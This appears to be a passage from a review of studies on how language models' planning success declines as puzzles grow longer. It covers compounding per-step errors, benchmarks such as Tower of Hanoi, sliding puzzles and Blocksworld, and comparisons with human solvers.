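In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (April 2026), Utsho, Ameen and colleagues reported abrupt drops on a wider set of tasks. They tested GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2, Qwen Plus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on nine kinds of puzzle. Each kind had five or six difficulty levels, and a program checked the answers. Averaged over all tasks, the pass rate fell most steeply between levels 3 and 4, but the level at which performance dropped abruptly varied by model and task.

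| Task | Where the models broke down |
|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | All passed levels 1 and 2. At level 4, all but Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 failed. |
| Water jugs (measuring out an exact volume with two jugs) | All passed levels 1 to 3. Only Gemini 3 Pro passed level 4, and none passed level 5. |
| Checker Jumping | Several failed from level 2. GPT-5 Pro lasted longest, and all had failed by levels 5 and 6. |
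| River crossing | Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Pro stayed reliable throughout. The others often failed from level 2 on. |
| Rubik's Cube | All passed levels 1 to 3. Only DeepSeek V3.2 passed level 6. |
| Boolean satisfiability (choosing true or false for each variable so that every condition holds) | All passed levels 1 and 2, and most failed from level 3. GPT-5 Pro passed all six. |
| Sudoku | Only Kimi K2 and GPT-5 Pro passed level 1. None got further. |

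The other two tasks were graph colouring and arithmetic puzzles in which letters stand for digits. Like Sudoku and Boolean satisfiability, they require a set of values rather than a sequence of actions, so they are not planning problems.

Utsho and colleagues compare the drops to a phase transition, like water freezing at a particular temperature. But their method would find a threshold even in a gradual decline, because they define it as the point where accuracy falls most steeply, and every declining curve has such a point. They also used only five or six levels, and difficulty can increase a lot from one level to the next. They acknowledge that a finer scale might show a gradual decline between levels. They don't report how many attempts each model made at each level, so a change from pass to fail could hide a success rate that fell gradually.

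They also treat the shape of the curve as evidence of how models reason. They hypothesize that genuine step-by-step reasoning would produce a gradual decline in success, and that an abrupt decline points to pattern matching. Their own formulas are evidence against this hypothesis. For the Tower of Hanoi, they estimate the chance of success as the accuracy of a single step raised to the power of the plan's length. The success rate of a model that followed the right procedure with occasional slips would therefore also fall sharply, because each extra disk roughly doubles the number of steps.

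GPT-5 Pro passed about 80% of all the tests but failed Sudoku beyond the first level. DeepSeek V3.2, a weaker model overall, was the only one to solve the hardest Rubik's Cube. A single limit on the length or difficulty of problems a model can solve would not explain these differences, so what each model had learned about each kind of puzzle probably mattered too.

### Small sliding puzzles in November 2025

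Unlike these studies, two studies of sliding puzzles scored the length of the valid plans. They also allow a rough comparison between models about a year apart.

The 8-puzzle is a 3×3 frame with eight numbered tiles and one empty space. A move slides a neighbouring tile into the space, and the goal is to put the tiles in order. The hardest arrangement needs 31 moves. *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (Schepanowski and Ling, 2025) tested GPT-5-Thinking, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5-mini and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B on 50 random arrangements. The models could not run code, and any valid solution counted.

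The models did poorly. GPT-5-Thinking solved 8% of the puzzles when given only the rules, and 30% when the prompt also included three examples worked out by a simple search method. Gemini solved one puzzle across three kinds of prompt, and Llama solved none. Gemini and Llama failed most often by making an illegal move.

Success did not fall steadily as the puzzles got harder. With the search examples, GPT-5-Thinking did as well on some medium-length puzzles as on shorter ones. Schepanowski and Ling infer that errors in tracking the board and choosing moves mattered more than difficulty. But each difficulty group had only ten puzzles, so each puzzle counts for ten percentage points of its group's score. The results are too coarse to show whether the decline was sharp or gradual.

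After a failure, the models got up to three more attempts, each starting from the last valid position. In one version, they were also told what had gone wrong and how many moves the shortest remaining solution needed. In that version, GPT-5-Thinking's success rate rose from 30% to 68%. Its solutions averaged 49 moves, against an optimal average of 21. Some of the extra moves may come from failed attempts, but this is still far from an all-or-nothing pattern in which successful plans are optimal.

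The extra attempts are the closest these studies come to letting the models practice, though the resemblance is weak. Gemini and GPT-5-mini reached their best result, 18%, when they received no feedback and continued from where they had stopped. When the prompt contained ordinary worked examples, both GPT-5 models did worse as the feedback became more detailed. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from saved progress and additional tries, except perhaps for GPT-5-Thinking with the search examples.

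In a final test, the models chose one move at a time from a list of all the valid moves. A program made each move, updated the board and prompted the model again, up to 50 times. This prevented illegal moves, but no model solved any of the puzzles. A run ended if the model returned to an earlier position, which happened in every trial for GPT-5-Thinking and in 92% for Gemini. GPT-5-mini usually continued until it reached the limit, making about 47 moves but only roughly six moves' worth of progress.

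Schepanowski and Ling conclude that the models plan badly even when they do not have to track which moves are legal. The result suggests that the models could not reliably judge which move led towards the goal. But the test also made planning harder. As described, each request gave the model the current board, the valid moves and its previous move, but no record of earlier positions or its plans. A model that had worked out a good ten-move sequence would have had to work it out again after the first move, and it could not have known whether it had already visited a position.

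### Larger sliding puzzles in October 2026

In October 2026, Ling and a new co-author published a larger study, *Verifiable Efficiency Limits of Innate LLM Planning in Sliding Puzzles* (Cheng and Ling, 2026). They tested seven models from OpenAI and Anthropic on 4×4 boards, some with up to three blocked cells. The 320 boards in the main test had shortest solutions of exactly 10, 20, 30 or 40 moves. Each model made 960 attempts, three per board. The prompt asked for the shortest plan, and the model had to give a complete plan in one answer, without tools.

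To separate the ways in which a plan can fall short, Cheng and Ling split their score into three factors:

SPE = R × Q × E

SPE stands for success-weighted plan efficiency. R is the share of plans that contain no illegal move. Q is the share of those legal plans that end at the goal. E, or economy, is the optimal length divided by the actual length, averaged over the plans that reach the goal. Plan length affects only E, so a model that always reaches the goal but takes extra moves scores 1 for R and Q and less than 1 for E.

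GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, produced 960 plans, of which 944 contained no illegal moves, so R is 944/960, or 0.983. Of those 944, 802 reached the goal, so Q is 802/944, or 0.850. These 802 plans had an average economy of 0.558. Multiplying R, Q and the average economy gives an SPE of about 0.466.

Averaging the scores of all attempts gives the same number, if each failure scores 0 and each success is scored by the rule that gave 0.6 to the wasteful ten-action plan for the three-block problem.

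| Model | R: legal plans | Q: legal plans that reach the goal | E: economy | SPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra | 100% | 100% | 0.830 | 0.830 |
| Fable 5 | 100% | 100% | 0.807 | 0.807 |
| Opus 5.5 | 100% | 100% | 0.745 | 0.745 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.3% | 85.0% | 0.558 | 0.466 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 98.2% | 85.7% | 0.541 | 0.456 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 95.2% | 63.0% | 0.629 | 0.377 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 96.6% | 58.0% | 0.615 | 0.344 |

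Astra, Fable 5 and Opus 5.5 completed all 960 attempts, so their success rates show no effect of difficulty. But their plans became more wasteful as the puzzles got longer. Their overall averages imply an economy of about 0.94, 0.92 and 0.86, respectively, for the two shorter lengths combined. Economy fell to 0.82, 0.79 and 0.73 on boards that needed 30 moves, and to 0.63, 0.60 and 0.54 on boards that needed 40. An economy of 0.63 on a 40-move board corresponds to a plan of about 63 moves, an optimality gap of nearly 60%.

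This is nearly the opposite of what Bohnet and colleagues described. The three models never failed, but only 26.7%, 24.0% and 10.1% of their plans were optimal. On a separate set of boards that needed 50 or 60 moves, they again completed every attempt but used an average of 71, 80 and 99 more moves than necessary. Those boards all had two or three blocked cells, so the longer solutions they required may not account for all of the increase in unnecessary moves.

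For the other four models, the share of legal plans that reached the goal fell gradually between the 10-move and 40-move boards. It went from 85.2% to 41.7% for Luna, 80.4% to 31.9% for Haiku, 94.2% to 76.6% for Sol and 92.5% to 79.5% for Sonnet. Their plans also became less economical. Sol, Sonnet and Luna produced no optimal plans in the main test, even on the 10-move boards.

Luna and Haiku had higher economy than Sol and Sonnet despite failing far more often. This is partly because a larger share of Luna's and Haiku's successes were on short boards. Cheng and Ling found the same ordering at each length, so the mix of lengths does not fully explain the difference. Luna and Haiku may still have solved the easier boards within each length. Comparing the four models only on boards they all solved would help settle this.

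The extra moves would fit a learned procedure. People often solve sliding puzzles by putting the tiles in place one row at a time, which works on any ordinary board but wastes moves. A model that did the same would complete every puzzle, but with plans longer than necessary. Cheng and Ling caution that one cannot tell from their scores how a model plans, but they kept the full lists of moves, so someone could check whether the models placed the tiles row by row.

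### What each study can say about graded competence

The studies measured different things, and only some of them could have detected each kind of graded result.

| Study | Success as problems grow | Quality of valid plans | Repeated attempts at one problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shojaee and colleagues | Gradual decline, then close to zero | Not scored | Mixed success and failure near the drop |
| Dellibarda Varela and colleagues | Hanoi fails from about eight disks; river crossing dips in the middle | Not scored | Ten per setting |
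| Utsho and colleagues | Mostly abrupt between coarse levels | Not scored | Number not reported |
| Schepanowski and Ling | Low, with no steady trend | Often far from optimal | Later tries continue from a new position |
| Cheng and Ling | No decline for three models, gradual for four | Worsens on longer problems | Three per board, reported only as averages |

The sharp drops in the first three studies are therefore drops in success rate, which does not measure whether the successful plans were optimal. In the two sliding-puzzle studies, models wasted moves even when they succeeded, so those models, at least, do not always either solve a puzzle optimally or fail. Neither study tested Gemini 3 Pro, so whether it would also waste moves on sliding puzzles is unknown.

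The two sliding-puzzle studies are also hard to compare because they used different kinds of boards, so the change from 30% to 100% is not clear evidence of a year's progress. To be certain of the optimal length, Cheng and Ling chose only boards that have a solution in which every move brings a tile one step closer to its place. Ordinary sliding puzzles often require moving a tile away from its place to let another one past, and the random 8-puzzles of 2025 included such cases.

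The results for Claude Haiku 4.5 suggest that this mattered. Anthropic released it in October 2025, so it belongs to the same generation as the models in the earlier study, yet it completed 56% of its attempts on the larger boards. Newer models may well be better at sliding puzzles, but to estimate fairly how much better, we would need to test both generations on the same boards, including some whose shortest solution moves tiles away from their places.

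## Can small errors at each step produce an all-or-nothing curve?

A model that rarely makes a mistake can still get most long plans wrong, because a plan checker rejects any plan with an illegal action and every extra step adds another chance of one. Small errors could explain much of the drop in success that Bohnet and colleagues observed, but errors at a constant rate would make success decline more slowly than it did in their Grand Challenge series.

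### How errors compound

Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p. Suppose also that p is the same at every step, that a mistake at one step does not make others more or less likely, and that the model never repairs a mistake. Its chance of getting two steps right is p × p, and its chance of completing a plan of n steps is

success = p^n

To find the length at which success falls to some level s, set p^n equal to s and take logarithms of both sides. This gives n ln p = ln s, so

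n = ln s / ln p

| Accuracy per step | Success at 10 steps | Success at 100 steps | Success at 1,000 steps | Length at which success is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 693 steps |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 6,931 steps |

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) derives the same formula and emphasises its encouraging side. When errors are rare, cutting the error rate to a tenth lets a model complete plans about ten times longer, even though a test of single steps would barely register the change from 99.9% to 99.99% accuracy. The AI researcher Yann LeCun drew a gloomier conclusion from similar assumptions in a 2023 talk, which included a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed".

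### How a gradual decline can look like a threshold

The formula has no threshold. For any constant p, success falls to 10% at about 22 times the length at which it is 90%, because ln 0.1 / ln 0.9 is about 21.9. A model that solves 90% of 50-step problems should still solve about 10% of 1,100-step problems.

But the decline looks steeper when problem size is counted in disks, as on the Tower of Hanoi. If DeepSeek-R1's errors came at a steady rate there, its 18.2% success with eight disks implies a rate of about 0.67% per move. A model with that rate would get these results:

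| Disks | Moves | Success |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 81% |
| 6 | 63 | 66% |
| 7 | 127 | 43% |
| 8 | 255 | 18% |
| 9 | 511 | 3% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.1% |

If the model stays equally reliable on each move, its success rate falls from 43% at seven disks to 3% at nine. DeepSeek-R1 did in fact solve almost none of the nine-disk puzzles. A constant error rate is enough to explain the drop from eight disks to nine, though this result doesn't prove that the model's error rate was constant.

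Testing each problem only once has a similar effect, because a problem the model would solve on a third of its attempts is recorded as either a pass or a failure.

Pass-or-fail scoring hides how close the failures were. With 99.9% accuracy per step, 1,000-step plans contain one mistake on average, and about 63% of them fail. If researchers could score each step separately, the same model would get 99.9% at every length.

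### The "mirage" argument

Researchers had a similar dispute about emergent abilities. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes these as abilities that smaller models lack and that appear suddenly beyond a certain size. In 2023, Schaeffer and colleagues argued that this suddenness might be a "mirage" created by the choice of metric. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes their central claim that "nonlinear or discontinuous metrics produce seemingly emergent abilities".

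Small errors at each step could produce an all-or-nothing curve because they compound. Suppose an answer has 100 tokens and counts as correct only if every token is right. As larger models raise accuracy per token from 90% to 99% and then to 99.9%, the share of fully correct answers rises from almost zero to 37% and then to 90%. The ability can seem to appear suddenly even though accuracy per token was improving throughout.

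Later studies found jumps that remained even with smoother scores. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) rescored partly trained models on two multiple-choice exams, using measures such as the probability a model assigned to the right answer. Performance was still better than random guessing only after the model's training loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, fell below a certain level.

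*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared models trained from different random seeds, the numbers that determine the random parts of training. It scored each addition model on the token that model predicted worst. Although this measure changes smoothly, the models still fell into separate clusters.

*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports large jumps in accuracy between nearby points in training. The researchers gave partly trained models simple sums after worked examples whose answers ran 1, 2, 3, so a model could continue the pattern instead of calculating. OLMo3-32B scored 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Similar jumps appeared in the probabilities that the models gave to right and wrong answers, so pass-or-fail scoring did not cause them.

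All of this concerns how abilities change with a model's size or training, whereas the binary shift concerns one finished model on increasingly long problems. The same lesson applies to both, which is that scoring can create an apparent threshold, but some thresholds remain under smoother scores.

### Testing the formula on the Grand Challenge

Bohnet and colleagues list the outcome of all 33 Grand Challenge problems, so we can check whether a constant error rate fits them. If each action counts as one step, the rate that best fits the ordinary Blocksworld results is about 0.215% per action. At that rate, Gemini 3 Pro would have a 90% chance of completing a plan of 49 actions, a 50% chance with 322 actions and a 10% chance with about 1,070.

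For the same problems reworded as graphs, the best constant rate is similar, about 0.18%. The table compares the number of problems Gemini solved with the number expected at these rates.

| Length of the optimal plan | Problems | Blocks: expected | Blocks: solved | Graph: expected | Graph: solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 to 142 | 10 | 8.5 | 10 | 8.7 | 7 |
| 236 to 422 | 5 | 2.7 | 5 | 3.0 | 1 |
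| 502 to 540 | 3 | 1.0 | 1 | 1.1 | 0 |
| 666 to 1,284 | 15 | 2.3 | 0 | 3.0 | 6 |

On the ordinary version, Gemini did better on the shorter problems and worse on the longer ones than expected from a constant error rate. Its first 15 plans were all correct and contain 2,252 actions in total. At a constant error rate of 0.215% per action, the chance of getting all of them right is 0.99785^2252, or about 0.8%. This figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because the run of 15 successes only stood out once the results were known. But the longest problems are also evidence against a constant error rate, since Gemini solved none of them and the expected number was about two.

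An error rate that rises with problem size fits better. If the rate is proportional to the length of the plan, the best fit is about 0.04% per action for a 100-action plan and 0.4% for a 1,000-action plan. The chance of solving all of the first 15 problems is then about 11%. This rise is plausible because the Grand Challenge problems grow in several ways at once. The smallest has 50 blocks and the largest has more than 5,000, so the model has to pick one fact out of a much longer list to find what sits on a given block.

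The evidence from High Towers is weaker. For the 33 problems that the researchers list individually, the best-fitting constant error rate is again about 0.2%. At that rate, the chance of solving the first eight, as Gemini did, is about 10%, which is too high to rule out a constant rate. But there were no successes beyond 619 actions, which suggests that the rate rises there too.

Results on the graph version of the Grand Challenge depart from the formula in the opposite direction. Gemini solved fewer short and medium-length problems than the formula predicts, and twice as many of the longest. This may be because its error rate varied between attempts. If it sometimes organised the problem well and made almost no mistakes, and at other times got confused early, length would matter less than the formula predicts. But with only one attempt per problem, this is hard to distinguish from luck.

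### When mistakes lead to more mistakes

The formula's assumptions also fail in more controlled tests. Sinha and colleagues measured how reliably models carry out a long task when they don't have to plan it. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn, the model received one or more words, looked up their numbers and added them to a running total.

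They first tested models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families with one word per turn and no written reasoning. All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet by the 15th turn, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. At a steady 99% accuracy per turn, that would not have happened until turn 69. The researchers also scored each turn separately, counting it as correct if the model updated its previous total correctly, even if that total was wrong. Accuracy by this measure fell as the task went on.

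To find out why accuracy declined, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with invented ones and varied how many were wrong. Accuracy at turn 100 was somewhat lower than at the start even when all the earlier answers were correct, so the length of the text accounts for part of the decline. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers increased. The researchers call this further drop "self-conditioning" and suggest that a model trained to continue text in the most likely way will tend to continue a text full of errors with more errors. The length of the text had almost no effect on the accuracy of very large models, but earlier wrong answers still reduced it.

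The effect disappeared in Qwen3's reasoning models, whose accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may not hold for a reasoning model that writes one long plan, because it has to build on what it has already written, including any mistakes. In the experiment, the software removed the reasoning from earlier turns, and the models did not refer back to their previous answers.

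Reasoning also greatly increased the number of steps that models could complete in a single turn. Without it, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not reliably add more than about six numbers. For models that used reasoning, the researchers looked for the largest number of steps that each completed with at least 80% accuracy. The last column below shows the error rate that the formula would imply from these results.

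| Model | Steps at 80% accuracy | Implied error rate per step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 0.01% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 0.05% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 0.06% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 0.19% |

The results show that models can fail at long tasks even when they don't have to work out what to do, though the models tested are from 2025 and adding numbers is much simpler than planning. The models were almost perfect at looking up numbers and at adding pairs of numbers when each task was tested separately, but they did worse at keeping a running total. Planning also requires tracking a changing state, so some failures on planning problems may come from errors in doing so.

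If one error makes further errors more likely, long runs could also split into good ones and disastrous ones. In *The Horizon Gap* (2026), Chen, Wang and Qu review research on AI agents, which carry out long tasks by repeatedly acting and observing the result. They consider independent errors a useful starting assumption that the evidence does not confirm. Their main example of a split is Vending-Bench, a test in which an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had a "meltdown" in some runs and rarely recovered. The meltdowns were not clearly linked to how full the model's context window (the text it can take into account at once) had become.

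Here the results are binary across repeated runs of the same task, whereas the shift in the Grand Challenge appears as problem size changes. An agent also has to continue from the situation its earlier actions created, while a model writing a plan can revise it before answering.

### A few steps that are much harder than the rest

Success can also drop abruptly if some steps are much harder than others. The general formula multiplies the accuracies of the individual steps, p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ, which need not be equal. Suppose a model is 99.99% reliable on 190 steps of a plan and 50% reliable on the other five. It gets nearly 99% of the steps right on average, but it completes the whole plan only about 3% of the time.

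In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found this pattern in Checker Jumping, a puzzle in which two rows of checkers swap sides. They gave the model the solution strategy and requested each move separately, showing only the current position. The model had to name the next move and write out the resulting position. This setup prevented earlier mistakes in the text from misleading the model, but it also prevented the model from noticing a mistake and going back.

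On the Tower of Hanoi, o4-mini made errors at a fairly even rate, never above 8% for any step with up to 12 disks. On Checker Jumping, it made almost no errors on most steps, but it got a few steps wrong more than half the time with 12 or more checkers of each colour. GPT-5.2 had similarly hard steps with 15 checkers of each colour. The hard steps were largely different for different models, so the difficulty did not come from the puzzle alone.

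Most of the mistakes were clerical. When o4-mini wrote out a long row of identical red checkers, it often left one out, while GPT-5.2 tended to add an extra blue one. Pushkin and Abbé suggest numbering the checkers, because the disks in the Tower of Hanoi are numbered and caused less trouble.

Voting among several answers to each request helped only up to a point, because most answers on the hard steps were wrong. The researchers therefore developed LEAD, which first samples several answers and accepts the result if they all match. If they differ, it has the model continue for eight moves from the current position and from a recent earlier one. It then takes votes on the disputed move until one option leads by three.

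| Checkers of each colour | Single answers | Voting on each step | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| 12 | 0% | 16% | 56% |

With 13 checkers of each colour, o4-mini succeeded in 76% of runs using LEAD. Looking ahead helped because a step could be hard from one starting point and easy from another. With 15 checkers of each colour, for example, GPT-5.2 got its hardest step right only half the time when it started at that step, but every time when it started two moves earlier.

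A model's success rate can also drop sharply once problems become large enough to contain a step it usually gets wrong. The Grand Challenge may contain such steps, but the published results do not show where Gemini's plans went wrong.

### Telling slips from systematic failures

Testing a model several times on each problem can distinguish these explanations. Random slips should make it pass some attempts and fail others on the same problem, while a systematic weakness should make it fail certain problems almost every time.

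Taking the majority of many answers removes most occasional mistakes but makes frequent ones nearly certain. Suppose a model answers one question correctly 70% of the time and another 30% of the time. The majority among 15 independent answers is right about 95% of the time on the first question and 5% on the second. The questions a model still gets wrong after voting are therefore mostly those on which it has a systematic problem.

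Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, used voting in this way on school maths problems. They took nine problem templates and varied the names and numbers to create about 100,000 versions of each. For each of the three small models they tested, they found a template on which a single detail accounted for 81–86% of the failures. For gpt-oss-20b, that detail was the fraction 2/7 in a problem about juggling balls. In one example, the model calculated 2/7 of 84 as 12 instead of 24. As they included more answers in each vote, the remaining failures clustered more around details like this.

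An average error rate would be misleading for a model that is almost perfectly reliable on most versions of a problem but much less reliable when a particular number appears. In a long plan, one calculation or lookup involving such a number could account for most of the failures.

Results for groups of similar questions can hint at the same thing, but less clearly. *DiagnosticIQ* (De Silva, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested models on industrial equipment maintenance, with about 44 questions for each of 118 rules. If a model were equally good at every rule, its accuracy would vary between rules by chance, with a standard deviation of about 0.07. The actual standard deviation averaged 0.222. De Silva and colleagues describe the results as bimodal, with peaks near complete success and complete failure, and suggest that models partly rely on recognising the shape of a rule.

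"Bimodal" is too strong, however, because on average only 18.8% of the rules had an accuracy of at most 10% or at least 90%. The questions about each rule also differed from one another, so the scores don't measure whether a model would get the same question right every time.

The graph versions of the problems are the closest thing the Grand Challenge has to repeated attempts. Of the 16 problems Gemini solved as blocks, it solved eight as graphs, and of the 17 it failed as blocks, it solved six as graphs. Success on one version was a poor predictor of success on the other. The six problems it solved only as graphs each needed at least 666 actions, so length alone did not make them unsolvable for Gemini.

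Repeating the ordinary version would be more informative. At the best constant error rate, Gemini should solve the 502-action problem, the first it failed, about 34% of the time, or about seven times in 20 attempts. Random slips at that rate would make it fail all 20 only about once in 4,000 such tests, so 20 failures would be strong evidence against that explanation. The researchers could then compare the failed plans to see whether they went wrong at the same action.

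## Are people more gradual than models, across difficulty and with practice?

The contrast between people and models depends on people doing gradually worse as problems get harder and gradually better with practice. Bohnet and colleagues compared Gemini with conventional planners, not with people, so the evidence has to come from other studies. In those studies, people's performance usually drops less than models' as puzzles get larger. But the best model in one large comparison declined about as smoothly as people did, and some of the human results are close to all-or-nothing.

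### Escape puzzles of increasing length

*AgentEscapeBench* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested people and 16 models on a set of 270 puzzles modelled on escape rooms. Each puzzle contains 5 to 25 tools and items. A tool might decode a message or do a calculation, and another tool may need its output as an input. Some items stay hidden until the player solves an earlier part. A player who fails to use a tool learns which inputs were wrong and can try again. The puzzles require a long chain of steps that depend on one another, but they are not quite planning problems, because players discover much of each puzzle as they go.

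People used the same interface as the models and received the same feedback. The table shows success rates for people and for the three models that attempted the hardest tier. Each tier had 60 puzzles except the last, which had 30.

| Tools and items | People | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 98.3% | 90.0% | 96.7% | 91.7% |
| 10 | 95.0% | 83.3% | 83.3% | 83.3% |
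| 15 | 85.0% | 80.0% | 70.0% | 83.3% |
| 20 | 81.7% | 71.0% | 53.3% | 60.0% |
| 25 | 80.0% | 60.0% | 43.3% | 13.3% |

People's scores fell by 18 points between the easiest and hardest tiers, compared with 30 for Opus and 78 for Gemini. Guo, Li and colleagues conclude that people adapt well to unfamiliar problems, while models' performance drops sharply on unfamiliar kinds of task.

The results for people and Opus also fit a constant error rate per step, counting each tool or item as one step. A rate of 0.9% predicts the human success rate to within four percentage points in every tier, and a rate of 1.75% predicts Opus's to within five. On this reading, people and Opus decline in the same way, and the gap between them widens only because Opus gets stuck about twice as often per step.

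Gemini's results don't fit this pattern. A rate of about 2% roughly matches its first four tiers, but it predicts 60% success in the last one, where Gemini solved 13%. On these longest puzzles, Gemini may have reached the test's step limit or lost track of earlier clues.

Pass-or-fail scoring doesn't show how much of a puzzle a model completed. Gemini completed an average of 74% of the parts in the last tier, down from 82% in the tier before, while its success rate fell by 47 points. The weaker MiniMax-M2 solved only 5% of the 20-part puzzles but completed 43% of their parts.

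The human figures come from one scored attempt per puzzle, and 30 of those 270 attempts failed. Guo, Li and colleagues also report that every puzzle had at least one human solver, so other people must have solved the 30 puzzles later. The failures could be slips or reflect differences in ability between participants, but they don't show that any puzzle was beyond people in general.

### Rush Hour in pictures and in text

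In the puzzle Rush Hour, the player moves vehicles out of the way so that a red car can leave a crowded car park. Zeller, Wiedemer and colleagues (2026), in *MentisOculi*, made a version with vehicles at odd angles and showed it to people and models as a picture. The puzzles had five levels of difficulty, based on the minimum number of moves needed, from one to five.

The human participants were five PhD students, two of whom co-wrote the study. They had 30 seconds per puzzle and were told to answer as quickly as possible. Their success fell as the puzzles got harder, but they still solved more than 60% at the hardest level. The researchers plotted each person's results separately, and the five differed noticeably only at that level, so averaging people with different abilities doesn't fully explain the decline.

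Zeller and colleagues describe a gradual decline in models' accuracy too, with no abrupt change between neighbouring levels. One model that they trained on 1,000 puzzles solved 100%, 93%, 43%, 40% and 17% of new puzzles across the five levels. Without special training, models did much worse than people, and none did better than chance at the hardest level. People's results looked like Gemini 3 Pro's only when the researchers excluded correct answers that took longer than about five to ten seconds.

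When the researchers described the same puzzles in text, giving the position, size and angle of every vehicle, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 performed about as well as people had with the pictures. Solving the text version requires calculating where vehicles would collide, which most people would find far harder than looking at a picture. So the gap between people and models on the picture version seems to come mainly from seeing the puzzle and keeping track of it visually, and is weak evidence about planning.

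People also spent longer on harder puzzles, whereas Gemini wrote no more reasoning tokens at level five than at level three. Zeller and colleagues conclude that models do not adapt their effort to the difficulty of visual puzzles. This doesn't seem to be true of text, since Gemini's reasoning on Blocksworld grew roughly in proportion to plan length.

### People's Blocksworld plans were nearly all-or-nothing

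In 2023, Valmeekam and colleagues asked 50 people to solve one Blocksworld problem each. Thirty-nine produced a valid plan, and 35 of those plans were optimal, although nobody had asked for the shortest plan.

| Result | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal plan | 35 | 70% |
| Valid but longer than necessary | 4 | 8% |
| No valid plan | 11 | 22% |

The human results are close to binary by the definition used here, because 92% of attempts were either perfect or failed. The figure for Gemini is 90% across Bohnet and colleagues' four ordinary Blocksworld series. Among valid plans, 90% of the human ones were optimal, compared with 70% of Gemini's.

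The similarity shows that a binary profile is not unique to language models, but it doesn't mean that people and Gemini plan alike. Gemini's problems were far larger than the human ones. The human problems had at most five blocks, and most needed no more than eight actions, which left little room to waste moves, as in High Towers.

People also had help that the models of the time did not. They first practised on another problem and were briefly shown its solution. For the real problem, they wrote out a plan and then translated it by choosing actions from a list. The researchers also checked the written plan in case of translation mistakes, and paid a bonus for a valid plan. The models received the rules and a worked example, and had to write the plan directly. The 78% is therefore a fair estimate of what people can do with a good interface, but comparing it with a model's single attempt favours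 people.

Since each person solved only one problem, the study cannot show how a person's success changes with problem size or practice. It also doesn't show how people would do on a problem that needs 500 actions. They might well make a mistake somewhere too, especially if they had to write the whole plan without moving any blocks.

### Different puzzles are hard for people and for models

Comparing how success declines for people and models as puzzles get harder requires a scale of difficulty that means the same thing for both. Assuming such a scale exists seems reasonable within one kind of puzzle, but the assumption can fail badly across different kinds.

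*Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems* (Wang, Insulla and Montanari, September 2026) compared 521 people with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The main test had 100 small puzzles of five kinds: arithmetic, mazes, placing chess rooks, Minesweeper and Sudoku. Each puzzle had several correct answers, and all were easy enough for people and models to solve reliably. The researchers measured difficulty by how long people took to reach a correct answer and how many reasoning tokens models used.

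Within each kind of puzzle, the puzzles that took people longer also tended to take models more tokens, with average correlations between 0.59 and 0.72. (A correlation of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no relation, and −1 means that the order is reversed.) Correlations between pairs of models were about as strong.

The correlations between people and models became negative, ranging from −0.51 to −0.32, when the researchers pooled all 100 puzzles, because differences between kinds of puzzle outweighed the agreement within each kind. Arithmetic puzzles, in which the player has to make 24 from four numbers, took people the longest on average but were the easiest for every model. Mazes were the hardest for the models but easier than average for people.

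This affects how to read a curve of success against difficulty. If researchers ranked a mixture of puzzles by how hard people found them, a model might fail some "easy" ones and solve many "hard" ones, making its competence look erratic. The comparison is fairer within one kind of puzzle, on a scale such as the number of blocks. However, response times and token counts measure effort rather than success, and nearly everyone solved these puzzles, so the study doesn't show whether people and models would begin to fail at the same sizes.

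It also found that people's answers were more varied than the models'. On a scale where 0 means always choosing the same solution and 1 means choosing all of them equally often, people averaged 0.82 and the models between 0.29 and 0.48. But the human figure combines many people, while each model's figure comes from running one model 100 times. The group would look varied even if each person always chose the same solution, as long as different people chose different ones.

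### How people improve with practice

The best evidence on human planning and practice comes from *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023), which used a version of noughts and crosses. Players try to get four pieces in a row on a board with four rows and nine columns. The rules take a minute to learn, but there are about 12 million billion possible unfinished positions, so nobody can work out every line of play.

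The researchers could not observe planning directly, so they fitted a computer model to each player's moves. The model scores each position based on simple patterns, such as three pieces in a row. It searches the most promising lines of play, discards moves that look bad, and sometimes misses a pattern. Planning depth is the length of the best line the model finds, and it estimates how many moves ahead the player thinks.

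Thirty people played against computer opponents over five sessions. Their estimated planning depth rose by about a quarter of a move per session, and they overlooked fewer patterns. Their Elo rating, a standard measure of playing strength, rose by about 90 points, enough to raise a player's expected score against an initially equal opponent from 50% to about 63% if the opponent doesn't improve. The researchers attribute 36 of these points to deeper planning and 46 to fewer oversights.

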